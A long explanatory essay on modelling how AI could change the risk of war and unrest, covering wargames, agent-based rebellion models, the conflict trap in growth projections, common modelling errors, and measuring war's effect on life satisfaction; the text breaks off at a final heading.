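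Simulations with human players can reveal options that a formula leaves out. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of them. In the exercises Predd and colleagues describe, a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an acute crisis that is also a step towards a transformed world.

Like the wargames between language models, these exercises start from a crisis, so they can't show how often crises begin. If 30 of 100 groups chose to retaliate, that would be weak evidence about the chance of escalation once such a crisis has begun. The evidence would be weaker still if the players knew one another's choices from an earlier game or all worked in Washington.

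With AI players, researchers can cheaply repeat such games thousands of times. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) puts AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. More runs would reduce the statistical error without explaining the escalation. Until someone explains it, a multiplier for AI advice in a crisis needs a wide range, perhaps from 0.8 to 2.

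### Simulating a rebellion

Unrest often spreads because people watch each other. An agent-based model, which simulates many individuals following simple rules, can represent this directly. In the best-known example, *Modeling civil violence* (2002), Joshua Epstein placed citizens and police on a grid. Each citizen's grievance is hardship × (1 − legitimacy), where legitimacy is how rightful the government seems. Citizens rebel if their grievance exceeds their perceived risk by more than a threshold, which Epstein set at 0.1. Perceived risk is a citizen's aversion to risk multiplied by their estimated chance of arrest, which falls as the number of rebels per police officer in view rises.

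A citizen with a hardship of 0.8 and a fear of risk of 0.5, under a government with a legitimacy of 0.5, has a grievance of 0.4. With one rebel for each officer nearby, the chance of arrest is 90% and the risk is 0.45, so the citizen stays quiet. With five rebels per officer, the chance of arrest falls to 37% and the risk to 0.18, so the citizen joins in, even though the grievance is still 0.4.

Long quiet periods in the simulation alternate with sudden outbreaks. Epstein also found that a sudden loss of legitimacy could set off a large outbreak, while a bigger but gradual loss did not, because the police arrested the few who rebelled at each step. If the result carries over to real countries, replacing 5% of workers with AI in one year could be more dangerous than replacing 15% over ten years, and a model that linked unrest only to total job losses would not capture this difference.

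The rules are plausible, but a simulation step does not correspond to a month or a year, and hardship has no obvious unit, so the model is more useful for choosing the shape of a relationship than its size. A modeller could use it to justify making the hazard of unrest depend on the change in unemployment as well as its level, and then estimate the size of that effect from data such as the European record of budget cuts and riots.

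### Checking which conditions fit together

Cross-impact analysis helps with the earlier step of choosing which scenarios to run. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The model divides the world of 2040 into 11 parts, such as conflict, type of government and information technology, and gives each part three to five possible states, which makes about 4 million combinations. Conflict, for instance, ranges from low violence to great-power war.

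The team made over 1,800 judgements, scoring from −3 to 3 how strongly one state would promote or inhibit another. Software adds up the scores within each combination. Suppose uncontrolled AI scores +2 for civil war and −2 for low violence, while strong democracy scores −3 and +3. The totals are −1 for civil war and +1 for low violence. Because low violence has the higher total, a world with uncontrolled AI, strong democracy and civil war is inconsistent. The software would change civil war to low violence and check again.

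Only 11 of the 4 million combinations were fully consistent. Nine describe what the team calls "Illiberal Decline", one describes a general collapse, and one describes a world much better than today's. The three that attract the most other combinations all include civil or proxy wars, illiberal democracy, low growth and an unmanaged rollout of information technology.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues go too far in calling the consistent combinations the world's most probable futures. Over 3 million combinations lead to Illiberal Decline in the software, but that does not make its probability 75%, because the count weights every starting combination equally, however little it resembles the present. The scores are also hard to interpret. A 3 indicates more confidence than a 1, but not necessarily a stronger effect, and a zero can mean no influence, influences that cancel out, or too much uncertainty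 to judge.

The method also selects conditions that sustain themselves. This suits long civil wars better than a great-power war that might last a few months, so a modeller should not drop a great-power war from the scenarios just because it fails the consistency test. A small matrix of this kind is still useful for picking four or five sensible combinations of speed, concentration, diffusion and cooperation, because it is quick to make and easy for critics to change.

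### Common errors and how to find them

Double counting is an easy error to make when mechanisms come from separate studies. Suppose a model has three multipliers of 1.3, one each for cheaper weapons, more frequent small wars and an arms race. Together they raise the hazard by a factor of 2.2. But if all three came from studies of how drones spread, the modeller may have counted one trend three times, and the true factor could be closer to 1.3.

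Kempkey and colleagues list five drivers that affect both of their formulas: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, great powers' fears of each other, the spread of AI capabilities, and the erosion of international norms. They flag the overlap but do not correct for it. A scenario modeller can write the driver next to each multiplier and look for repeats. Any driver that appears more than once should become its own variable. Switching that variable off should return every multiplier that depends on it to 1, and any multiplier that stays high needs separate evidence.

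A shared driver also makes bad events cluster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a sudden AI breakthrough this year, and that it would raise the hazards of war and of major unrest from 2% to 20% each. Averaged over both possibilities, each hazard is 3.8%. If the model draws the two events independently, both happen in 0.14% of years. If it first draws whether the breakthrough occurs and then applies the matching hazards, both happen in 0.44% of years, about three times as often. The average number of wars is the same either way, so the modeller can't detect the error from averages, but can by comparing the worst 1% of runs with and without the shared draw.

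Events that coincide may also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 analysis from Stanford, projects 19 indicators to 2075 and finds that the world recovers from a very severe single catastrophe within 25 years. When the same model includes a "modest interaction effect" between three to five catastrophes, economic decline alone puts humanity on a path towards extinction. The interaction is an assumption, so the modeller should vary it before believing either result. For example, three crises that each cut income by 10% reduce it by 27% in total, but the loss rises to 41% if each cut after the first is 50% larger than the one before.

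Leaving out effects that lower the risk is harder to notice, because nothing in the model looks wrong. The omission can start with a study's research question. Kempkey and colleagues set out to examine ways in which small wars could increase the risk of a great-power war, so all their main pathways raise the risk. They do mention offsetting effects, including AI that improves early warning and technical standards that help people recognise AI-generated images. Including such effects can change the result considerably. For example, multipliers of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 give a combined factor of 2.3, but including two more multipliers of 0.7 and 0.8 lowers it to 1.3. If every multiplier in a scenario is above 1, the modeller should look for missing effects that lower the risk or explain why there are none.

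Multiplying rough guesses and reporting all the digits gives false precision. Suppose each of the four terms in the first formula could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of 4, so a hazard reported as 0.4% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16. A modeller can test whether a conclusion depends on these guesses by replacing each input with another value that a reasonable expert might choose. If the conclusion changes, such as which of two scenarios is safer, the model does not support it well.

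The hardest error to detect is relying on a relationship that no longer holds. Great-power wars were about 3.5 times as frequent in 1648–1789 as in 1815–1913, so someone who used the earlier rate in 1815 would have forecast far too many wars, even with good data and correct arithmetic.

Kempkey and colleagues worry that something similar could happen to the lessons of the Cold War, but in the more dangerous direction. They think the superpowers' restraint depended on practised communication with each other, having hours to make decisions, patrons being able to stay out of their allies' fights, and a shared understanding of which actions risked nuclear war. AI could weaken each of these, for example through automated reactions and forged messages.

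No statistical test can find a break that hasn't happened yet, but a modeller can list the conditions behind each past relationship and ask which ones the scenario changes. The modeller can also assign a probability to a break. Suppose the historical record implies a 0.5% annual hazard of great-power war, but there is a 20% chance that the record no longer applies and the true hazard is 2%. The chance of war over thirty years is then about 20%, compared with 14% if the modeller trusts the record completely.

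## Linking conflict and economic growth year by year

A war that begins in 2030 can still lower incomes in 2050, because the economy loses years of growth and because a poorer country is more likely to fight again. Economists call this cycle the conflict trap. To capture it, a scenario model has to update conflict and income together every year. If the modeller took incomes from a standard projection and added wars afterwards, the income lost to one war would never raise the risk of another.

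### A century without wars

A widely used projection from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows the Democratic Republic of the Congo becoming as rich as France by 2100, while Bangladesh reaches only about 60% of French income. Hegre, Petrova and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Economic Models Ignores the Impact of War in Poor Nations*, point out that the Congo was richer than Bangladesh in 1970. By 2016 it was much poorer, after thirty years of Mobutu's corrupt government and a devastating civil war.

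The OECD's model assumes convergence, meaning that poor countries catch up as they educate their workers, attract capital and adopt technology from richer countries. It leaves out corruption and armed conflict, so it projects that the Congo, which past wars left far behind, will catch up without being interrupted by another war.

The OECD produced these figures for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about society in the 21st century that climate researchers combine with different amounts of warming. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024) summarises them:

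- SSP1, sustainability: inequality falls, and people use less energy and material.
- SSP2, middle of the road: current trends continue, with large differences between countries.
- SSP3, regional rivalry: nationalism and regional conflicts return, and investment in education and technology declines.
- SSP4, inequality: some groups and countries pull further away from the rest.
- SSP5, fossil-fuelled development: economies grow by burning more coal and other fossil fuels.

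SSP3 mentions regional conflicts, but its growth figures include no wars. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, object that the developing world has never seen steady convergence without major disruptions. According to PRIO's *Can we predict climate change impacts on future peace and security?*, even in SSP3 the poorest countries grow far faster than they have in recent decades. Research from the Pardee Center at the University of Denver suggests that SSP4, which sounds pessimistic, might be a best case for growth and convergence. A modeller who uses these pathways therefore probably starts with incomes that are too high, before making any assumption about AI.

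### Putting the wars back

*Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016) estimated how social and economic conditions affected civil conflict in each country between 1960 and 2013. It then simulated conflict in every year from 2014 to 2100 along each pathway. The pathways with high investment in broad development reduced conflict most, especially in the poorest countries, and SSP1 was as peaceful as SSP5, the conventional growth pathway.

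In that simulation income affected conflict, but conflict did not affect income. Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023), in *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, added the missing link. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate from past data how a country's risk of conflict depends on conditions such as its income and recent conflicts.
2. Calculate each country's risk for the year and draw at random whether it is in conflict.
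3. Lower growth in the countries that are in conflict.
4. Update every country's income, which changes its risk for the next year.
5. Repeat until 2100, and run the whole simulation many times.

Petrova and her co-authors ran their model with and without conflict and subtracted the difference from the OECD's projections. They found that conflict lowers expected income by 25% on average across countries.

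A rough calculation gives a similar figure. According to *Projecting economic growth in the shadow of armed conflict* (2023), a presentation of the work, internal conflict typically affects 15–20% of countries each year and costs each of them about 2% of income a year. This lowers average growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which adds up to a loss of 22–28% between 2017 and 2100.

The loss is largest under SSP3 and SSP4, but its exact size is unclear. The presentation gives an average reduction of 20–30% across countries, and an accumulated global impact of 29% under SSP1 and SSP5 and 46% under SSP3 and SSP4. These must be different measures, because 46% is outside the first range. The ranking of the pathways is therefore more reliable than the gaps between them.

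The losses are also uneven. Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines lose 50–70% of their potential income. Because many of the worst losses are in poor countries, a 25% average across countries does not mean the world economy would be 25% smaller.

Even the corrected figures may be too optimistic, because they no longer assume peace but still assume that poor countries' incomes converge with those of rich countries. If the largest reduction in the presentation, 71%, applied to the Congo, the country would still have nearly 30% of French income in 2100.

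Petrova and Hegre (2024) provide the conflict-adjusted incomes for each country and pathway online. These incomes are a better baseline than the original figures, but they already account for the expected cost of civil wars, so a modeller who starts from them should subtract only the cost of the extra conflict that AI causes.

### How one war leads to another

*Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap* (Hegre, Nygård and Ræder, 2017) describes four pathways in the trap. A conflict makes fighting more likely to continue, restart after a pause, intensify, or spread.

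Margalef and Mueller (2025), in *Caught in a Trap*, measured the economic cost of conflict continuing or recurring. They count a country as in conflict when violence kills more than 9.35 people per million in a year, because growth clearly falls once deaths exceed roughly that level. In a country of 50 million, the threshold is about 470 deaths a year, so a small border clash would not count.

Their model is a Markov process, in which the chance of conflict next year depends only on the country's current state. They estimated these chances from data for 1989–2021:

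| Current state | Chance of conflict next year |
|---|---|
| In conflict | 76% |
| First year of peace | 22% |
| Second year of peace | 16% |
| Third year of peace | 9% |
| Fourth to seventh year of peace | 3–7% |
| Stable peace | 2% |

A conflict lasts 4.2 years on average. Multiplying the yearly chances of staying at peace gives a 48% chance of lasting all seven years, so about half of the countries that stop fighting relapse before reaching stable peace. A country that enters the trap therefore averages about two conflicts and almost nine years of fighting in total.

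Each year of conflict lowers growth by 3.2 percentage points. Margalef and Mueller simulated 100,000 countries that all start in conflict and compared them with countries that stay at peace. After 30 years, income per person was almost 20% lower on average in the countries that started in conflict. Under the same assumptions, the loss would be about 12% if conflict never came back, so relapses account for a large part of the loss.

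The often-quoted loss of up to 50% applies to the worst tenth of simulations for the more conflict-prone countries. The average loss for these countries was about 30%, compared with 15% for the rest. The loss from a year of fighting was about the same for both groups, but conflicts in the more conflict-prone countries lasted longer and recurred more often.

Margalef and Mueller's 20% and Petrova's 25% measure different losses. The 20% is the loss 30 years after a conflict begins. The 25% is the loss by 2100 averaged over all countries, including those that stay at peace. A modeller can use the first to check the loss from a simulated war and the second to check the whole baseline.

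Both results depend on how well economies recover. Margalef and Mueller found no clear burst of growth after conflicts end, but Peace Science Digest describes evidence for a "phoenix effect", in which countries return to their expected output within about ten years of peace. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), writing for the IMF, found that output rebounds only if peace lasts, and then only modestly. In their data about 40% of countries relapse within five years, so many would be fighting again before a ten-year recovery was complete. A model could allow some catch-up growth in each year of peace and stop it when conflict returns.

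### A two-state example

The link between hazards and growth is easier to see with only two states, peace and conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country at peace has a 2% chance of entering conflict each year, and a country in conflict has a 20% chance of leaving it. Over a long period, the country must enter conflict as often as it leaves. If s is the share of years it spends in conflict, then:

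0.02 × (1 − s) = 0.20 × s

This gives s = 0.02/0.22, or 9%. If AI multiplied the onset hazard by 1.5, to 3%, the share would be 0.03/0.23, or 13%.

Suppose income grows by 2% in a year of peace and shrinks by 1% in a year of conflict. Average growth is about 1.7% a year with the lower hazard and 1.6% with the higher one. For a country that starts at peace, income after thirty years is on average 6% lower than under unbroken peace in the first case and 9% lower in the second. The multiplier of 1.5 therefore lowers income after thirty years by about 3% on average.

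Few countries would have this average experience. With a 2% hazard, 55% of countries avoid conflict for all thirty years and lose nothing, while the others lose 14% on average. With a 3% hazard, only 40% avoid conflict, and the others lose 15% on average. The higher hazard mainly increases the number of countries that suffer a conflict and barely changes their average loss.

Making conflicts longer can do as much damage as making them more frequent. If the onset hazard stayed at 2% but the chance of a conflict ending fell from 20% to 13.3%, the country would again spend 13% of years in conflict. Cheap drones that let both sides keep fighting might have this effect, and a model that included AI's effect only on onset would leave it out.

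The example leaves out the conflict trap, because its country is as safe one year after a war as fifty years after. To include the trap, the modeller can add Margalef and Mueller's years of unstable peace and let the hazard depend on income.

### Where AI enters

AI can change four inputs in this loop: the chance that a conflict begins, the chance that it ends, the growth lost in each year of fighting, and growth in peacetime. Peacetime growth could matter most over several decades, though it is easy to overlook in a study of war.

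Suppose each doubling of income cuts the onset hazard by a quarter (another invented figure). With growth of 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years and the hazard falls from 2% to 1.5%. If AI raises growth to 4%, income roughly quadruples over the same period and the hazard falls to about 1.1%. AI's direct effects on conflict would then have to raise the hazard by a third to cancel the benefit of faster growth.

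This benefit depends on the assumption that richer countries are safer, which is true on average but may not hold for growth from AI. *Why do some poor countries see armed conflict while others do not?* tests the assumption with data on ten economic sectors in 40 countries since 1969. Poor countries with a relatively productive modern sector had less conflict than countries with similar incomes but a less productive one. The proposed reason is that a productive modern sector makes rebellion less attractive by raising wages, but the study found no decisive evidence for any particular mechanism.

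If the risk of conflict depends on wages rather than average income, AI could raise national income without making the country safer. A mine that replaced its workers with machines, for example, would increase output but leave more young men without work. The modeller should therefore run one version in which the hazard depends on average income and another in which it depends on wages or on the incomes of the poorest half of the population.

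AI could also change how quickly poor countries catch up. In the OECD's model, capital flows to them partly because they have plenty of labour, which would attract less capital if AI could do the same work. But AI is easy to copy, so it could also speed up the transfer of technology. AI could therefore make the Congo's projected income in 2100 much higher or lower, even before the model simulates any wars.

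### What the loop leaves out

These simulations deal mainly with civil conflict, so they leave out many of the ways AI could cause a war between states. Income is also a less useful guide to the risk of such wars. Russia and Ukraine went to war although both are much richer than the Congo, and a great power can remain dangerous as its economy grows.

The economic losses from interstate war also depend on where it is fought. Balima and colleagues found that conflicts lower output in the countries where the fighting takes place by about 3% at the start and 7% within five years. Countries that took part in major wars elsewhere had no statistically significant loss on average. Neighbours and trading partners lost about 1% or less in the first two years, and the effect then faded. A model therefore needs to represent where a war takes place as well as who is fighting.

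Those averages come from wars since 1945 and are a poor guide to a war between the United States and China. Trading partners can usually find other suppliers when a small economy stops exporting, but they could not easily replace the two largest economies at once. The modeller has to set the worldwide cost of such a war separately.

Most of the simulations also treat countries as nearly independent. Conflict can spread to neighbours, but wars do not otherwise affect growth in other countries. AI could affect dozens of countries in the same year, for example by replacing their call-centre workers, so the model needs a random draw shared across countries for such shocks.

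### How well the forecasts have done

Researchers test a conflict model by checking how well it predicts data they didn't use to estimate it. Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, estimated their model on data for 1970–2000 and tested it on 2007–2009. It scored 0.937 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of countries, one in conflict and one at peace, the model gives the country in conflict a higher risk 94% of the time.

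A stricter test is to publish forecasts and wait. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, compared that model's published forecasts with what happened in 2010–2018:

| A forecast counts as "war" if the probability is at least | Wars predicted | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 30% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

The model correctly predicted conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the war in Sri Lanka, but missed the wars in Libya and Syria, which followed sudden political upheavals that the model did not include. It was better at predicting which countries would have a war than when. A more technical version of the assessment, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (2021), adds that the model did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones and missed some important regional shifts.

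These scores look better than they should because conflict is persistent. In Margalef and Mueller's data, 76% of countries in conflict are still in conflict a year later, and 98% of those in stable peace remain at peace. A forecaster who always predicted no change would usually be right, but would never predict a new war. PRIO's report *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* describes the same weakness in much more sophisticated models, which still fail to predict sudden changes in violence.

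VIEWS, a system run by PRIO and Uppsala University, forecasts conflict up to three years ahead. Hegre et al. (2020) report that it did well in its first eighteen months compared with earlier tests. PRIO published a list of the ten countries where VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026, based on data through October 2025. Iran was not on the list, although the United States and Israel fought a major campaign there in 2026.

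In a model of average incomes over thirty years, an error in the timing of conflict does little harm, but an error in the overall trend matters much more. In the 2013 forecast, the share of countries with internal conflict falls from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. In 2025 UCDP recorded conflicts in 35 countries, about 18% of the total, though this includes fighting between states. If 7% of countries were in conflict, the rough calculation above would give an income loss of about 11% by 2100, less than half of Petrova's estimate. Modellers should therefore test one baseline in which conflict declines and another in which it doesn't.

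### International Futures

Instead of building all this from scratch, a modeller can use International Futures, a free model from the Pardee Center that links population, health, education, the economy and politics in nearly every country. It estimates each country's yearly probability of internal war, a category that includes revolutions, ethnic wars and genocides.

According to the Pardee Center's *Equations* page, the probability of internal war rises with infant mortality and the share of young adults, and when economic growth falls. It is lower in countries that trade more, and highest in countries between full democracy and full autocracy. If the recent average growth rate drops by one percentage point, the probability rises by about four points. Above an income of $18,000 per person, slow growth and a young population make much less difference.

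The model also includes the conflict trap. Each year, 60% of the past level of conflict carries over, so if a crisis adds ten percentage points to a country's risk, about two remain after three years. Each neighbour with a risk above 20% adds ten points. A country with a risk of 15% and one such neighbour therefore rises to 25%, which is enough to raise the risk of its own neighbours.

In a simulation of 1960–2010, the equations alone explained only 19% of the variation in internal war between regions and over time. The Pardee Center then added settings for severe repression and foreign intervention, which raised the figure to 61%. But its researchers chose these settings using events that a forecaster in 1960 could not have known about, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the 61% does not measure how well the model predicts the future.

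International Futures also works with probabilities instead of drawing individual wars at random. In the two-state example, this would be like giving every country a loss of about 6%, when more than half lose nothing and the rest lose 14%. The average is the same, but the model would understate how many people fall into deep poverty. A modeller interested in the worst outcomes has to add random draws.

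The model is more useful for comparing scenarios. *Blessed are the peacemakers* (Moyer, 2023) uses it to compare a baseline with a scenario in which internal conflict stops in 2022. In the baseline, 148 million more people live in extreme poverty in 2030 and 165 million more in 2050, about a third of all extremely poor people that year.

Coups and other abrupt regime changes have their own equations, but these are older and less developed, and the Pardee Center recommends focusing on internal war instead. Conflict between states is in another part of the model, which Hughes (2014) documents in *IFs Interstate Politics Model Documentation*. A scenario about AI-enabled coups or a race to AGI would therefore need hazards from outside the internal war equations.

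The Pardee Center's *Modeling AI* added indices of AI's progress to International Futures but left AI's effects for later work. It listed productivity, labour and trade as the places to start, and did not include conflict. For now, users can enter AI's effect on conflict through the multiplier on the probability of internal war that the Pardee Center's *Security* page describes. If they also raise growth to reflect AI, the multiplier should cover only AI's other effects, such as better surveillance or cheaper weapons, because faster growth already lowers that probability in poorer countries.

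## Converting conflict into changes in well-being

A simulation of conflict and growth outputs each country's income, deaths and form of government for every year. To compare scenarios, the modeller has to convert these into a measure of well-being, and the choice of measure can determine which scenario looks worse.

### Choosing a measure

Income per person is the easiest measure to project, but it covers only people who are still alive. If a war kills 2% of a country's people and cuts output by 1%, income per person rises by about 1%. The measure also includes arms production but omits fear, grief and lost freedom.

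Healthy life-years, the years people live in good health, reflect deaths and injuries, but an adult who stays healthy through a year of bombardment loses nothing on this measure. The data can also be out of date. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, had data on healthy life expectancy only up to 2021 and extrapolated the rest, so its figures can't reflect the deaths in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

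Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their own lives. The Gallup World Poll, which covers most countries, uses a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for the respondent) to 10 (the best possible). The answers can reflect anything people care about, including things a modeller would not have thought to count. Their main weakness for studying war is that they leave out the people it kills.

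Composite indices combine several measures, such as income, health and education, using fixed weights. An index could include battle deaths, but its designers would have to decide how many deaths are as bad as a given loss of schooling. Helliwell and colleagues rank countries by people's own ratings of their lives, partly to avoid such judgements.

Life satisfaction for the living, with a separate term for deaths, covers the most ground. Well-being-years put both in the same unit.

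### Life satisfaction in 2050

*Feasible future global scenarios for human life evaluations* (Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith, 2019) projected life satisfaction using six variables. Two are material (income and healthy life expectancy), and four are non-material: having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, giving to charity, and perceived corruption.

They first compared each country's averages for 2005–2007 and 2014–2016, and estimated how changes in the six variables went with changes in life satisfaction across 108 countries. Their estimates imply the following:

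| Change in a country | Change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Income falls by 25% | −0.19 |
| Share of people with someone to count on falls by 10 percentage points | −0.26 |
| Share satisfied with their freedom falls by 10 points | −0.17 |
| Perceived corruption rises by 10 points | −0.10 |
| Healthy life expectancy falls by five years | No significant change |

They then asked how fast each variable could plausibly change. If a tenth of countries had recently seen a trend at least that good or that bad, they assumed that any country could sustain it until 2050. This gave a range of world averages for 2050, starting from 5.24 in 2016:

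| What changes | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Income, using OECD projections | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Income and life expectancy, using recent trends | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Non-material factors, using recent trends | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The non-material range is almost four times as wide as the range from material trends. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the non-material scenarios push several variables to their extremes at once, while the material ones in effect change only income. When Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith instead estimate the effects from year-to-year changes, the non-material range is 4.2 to 6.2, only about twice as wide as the material one. The finding that non-material factors matter more therefore looks fairly solid, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

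### Adding conflict to the projections

None of these projections, including the OECD figures from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, simulates a war. A modeller can add conflict through income, through social support and freedom, or through a direct penalty for each year of war.

Syria provides a rough test of how much the existing variables capture. Cheung, Kube and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of the Syrian conflict on population well-being*, used Gallup interviews with more than 11,000 Syrians. Between 2009 and 2013, the share with someone to count on fell from 84% to 59%, the share satisfied with their freedom fell from 75% to 46%, and household income fell by 27%. With Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith's estimates, these changes predict a fall in life satisfaction of 1.4 points, but the actual fall was 2.3. By 2015, social support had dropped further, so the predicted fall from 2009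 was 1.8 points, but life satisfaction had partly recovered and was 1.5 points below its 2009 level.

The variables therefore predict the rough size of the loss but not its timing. A modeller who lowered social support and freedom during a war and then subtracted another two points for the war itself would count much of the harm twice.

A direct term can also be far too small. *Extending a Global Climate-Population Model to Simulate Impacts on Human Well-Being* (Homer, 2024) calculates world happiness with an equation that includes stability and peace, measured from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.15. If stability fell from 0.6 to 0.1, happiness would fall by less than 0.1 points. The model also projects the number of refugees and displaced people, but the happiness equation does not include them. The small weight may suit a world average in which most countries are at peace, but it would badly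 understate the loss in a country at war.

Deaths need a separate term whichever method the modeller uses. In Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith's main model, the estimated effect of life expectancy on life satisfaction is slightly negative, though statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this means that a war would slightly raise average life satisfaction by shortening lives.

### How much war lowers life satisfaction

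The measured effects vary enormously. *War and Happiness* (Coupé and Obrizan, 2024) reviews the research, and the table combines some of the results it reports with Gallup's figures for Syria and Ukraine. The scales differ slightly between studies.

| Case | Change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Syria, 2010 to 2013 | −1.8 |
| Ukraine, 2021 to 2022 | −0.7 |
| Countries with a civil war, compared with others | −0.4 |
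| Villages in southern Thailand where violence occurred | −0.15 |
| People whose families suffered death or injury in the Second World War, over 60 years later | −0.1, or no significant effect |

The Syrian figure starts in 2010 because life satisfaction had already fallen from 5.3 to 4.5 in the two years before the war. Cheung and colleagues measure the decline from 2008, which overstates the war's harm. Even so, life satisfaction fell further in Syria than in any of the other 162 countries they examined. They found no large declines in other countries with wars or major protests, perhaps because national averages hide declines in the worst-hit places.

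Whether a war harms people far from the fighting seems to depend on its scale. In Syria, people who had been displaced, or whose household had lost a member or its main income, were about as dissatisfied as everyone else. In Ukraine after 2014, when the fighting was confined to the east, Coupé and Obrizan found that happiness fell sharply in the areas at war and changed little elsewhere. A model could apply the loss of well-being to the whole population when a war spreads across a country, and only to the affected regions when it stays local.

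A single well-being penalty for every country at war would be wrong for both Israel and Lebanon. Israel ranked eighth in the world for life satisfaction in 2023–2025, with an average of 7.2, despite fighting on several fronts. The Jerusalem Post quotes a happiness researcher who attributes this to family ties, community and faith, but warns that the ranking does not show the psychological harm of the war. Lebanon averaged 3.7, but its economy had collapsed before its latest war with Israel.

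### Displacement, unrest and repression

Researchers have rarely separated displacement from the other harms of war. One study in Coupé and Obrizan's review found that people whose household had experienced displacement, injury or death were about seven percentage points less likely to be happy. The study does not isolate the effect of displacement, and a modeller cannot convert its result directly into points on the ladder.

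Unrest has a much smaller and briefer effect. Le and Tran, in *Social unrest, subjective well-being, and active government*, matched answers to the World Values Survey with the IMF's index of reported unrest in the month before each interview. In their fullest model, a tenfold rise in the index was associated with a fall in life satisfaction of about 0.055 points on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 0.35 points for being unemployed. The effect was no longer detectable after two months.

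A lasting loss of democracy could reduce well-being far more than the unrest itself. In the same model, a fall of 0.5 on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of 0.36 in life satisfaction. A country of 50 million would then lose 18 million well-being-years every year, compared with a loss of about 0.2 million from a month of tenfold unrest. These are correlations, and other changes may accompany a loss of democracy. But they suggest that unrest affects life satisfaction mostly through its effects on the government and the economy, so a model that counted only the protests would leave out most of the effect.

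Life satisfaction in Afghanistan is very low even though the main war ended when the Taliban took power in 2021. The national average fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 editions of the World Happiness Report, to 1.45, and the average for women was only 1.26. Poverty and repression have both contributed since 2021, but the averages don't show how much each did. A model that returned life satisfaction to normal as soon as the fighting stopped would have greatly overestimated it.

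### Do people adapt?

Psychologists have often found that life satisfaction recovers after a shock. People who follow a war from a distance seem to recover quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine, people's well-being took about two months on average to return to normal, according to research described in Medical Xpress (2024).

Ukrainians have not recovered in the same way. According to Gallup, their average rating of their lives fell from 5.3 in 2021 to 4.6 in 2022, and Helliwell and colleagues give an average of 4.7 for 2023–2025. Other polls disagree about the recent trend. In Gradus' *Fewer Donations, Unwavering Trust in the AFU, and Fears and Hopes* (2026), the share of Ukrainians who described their quality of life as low rose from 65% in June 2024 to 75% in February 2026. But Korabelov.info's *Despite the fifth year of the war, 71% of Ukrainians said they were happy* (2026) reports that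 the share who called themselves happy in a poll rose from 58% in December 2024 to 71% in mid-2026. People may be finding ways to be happy as conditions get worse, so a modeller should not mix answers about quality of life and happiness in one series.

Hope and present satisfaction can also move in opposite directions. RFBerlin's *Four Years On* (2026) shows that in 2021 Ukrainians expected their lives to improve by about one point over the next five years, and in 2022 by more than three points. A later Gallup survey found that this optimism had begun to fade.

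Evidence on well-being after a war ranges from full recovery to small effects that last for decades. Coupé and Obrizan cite studies of Holocaust survivors and retired American veterans that found no lasting difference in life satisfaction, but Australian veterans of the Korean War were still much less satisfied than similar men five decades later. A reasonable starting point is to assume no adaptation during the war and gradual recovery afterwards, and to test faster and slower recoveries.

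### Who is missing from the surveys

Surveys leave out the people a war harms most, including the dead and those in the most dangerous areas, whom interviewers cannot safely reach. Gallup's Syrian samples represented only 66% of the population in 2013 and 68% in 2015. In the 2015 sample, 19% of people were displaced within Syria, compared with an estimated 33% of the population.

Refugees also drop out of their country's average well-being score. About six million of Ukraine's 41 million people left after the invasion. If the 35 million who stayed average 4.6 and the refugees average 4.0, the average for everyone is 4.5. If the refugees average 6.0, it is 4.8. That difference of 0.3 is nearly half the measured fall of 0.7, so the model should follow refugees as a separate group.

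Even people who can answer may be hard to sample. Gallup's *Ukraine 2025 Methodology* (2026) describes 1,000 telephone interviews with people who had mobile phones, and Ipsos' *Ukraine Political Sentiment* (2026) lists displacement, damaged infrastructure and limited access near the front as problems for its poll.

War can also change what people are willing to say. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) notes that Ukrainians want to show the outside world that they are united, which may hide real tensions. In a dictatorship, fear can lead people to say they are happier than they are.

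People may also judge their lives by a different standard during a war. The share of Syrians who reported physical pain fell from 38% in 2008 to 15% in 2015. Cheung and colleagues suggest that minor pain may not seem worth mentioning when neighbours are dying. But most of the fall came before the war began, so something else must explain much of it.

Averaging over several years can also hide a war's effect on well-being. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by three-year averages, so a two-point fall in a single year would appear as a fall of about 0.7 points. A model with yearly steps should use the annual figures.

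### An example in well-being-years

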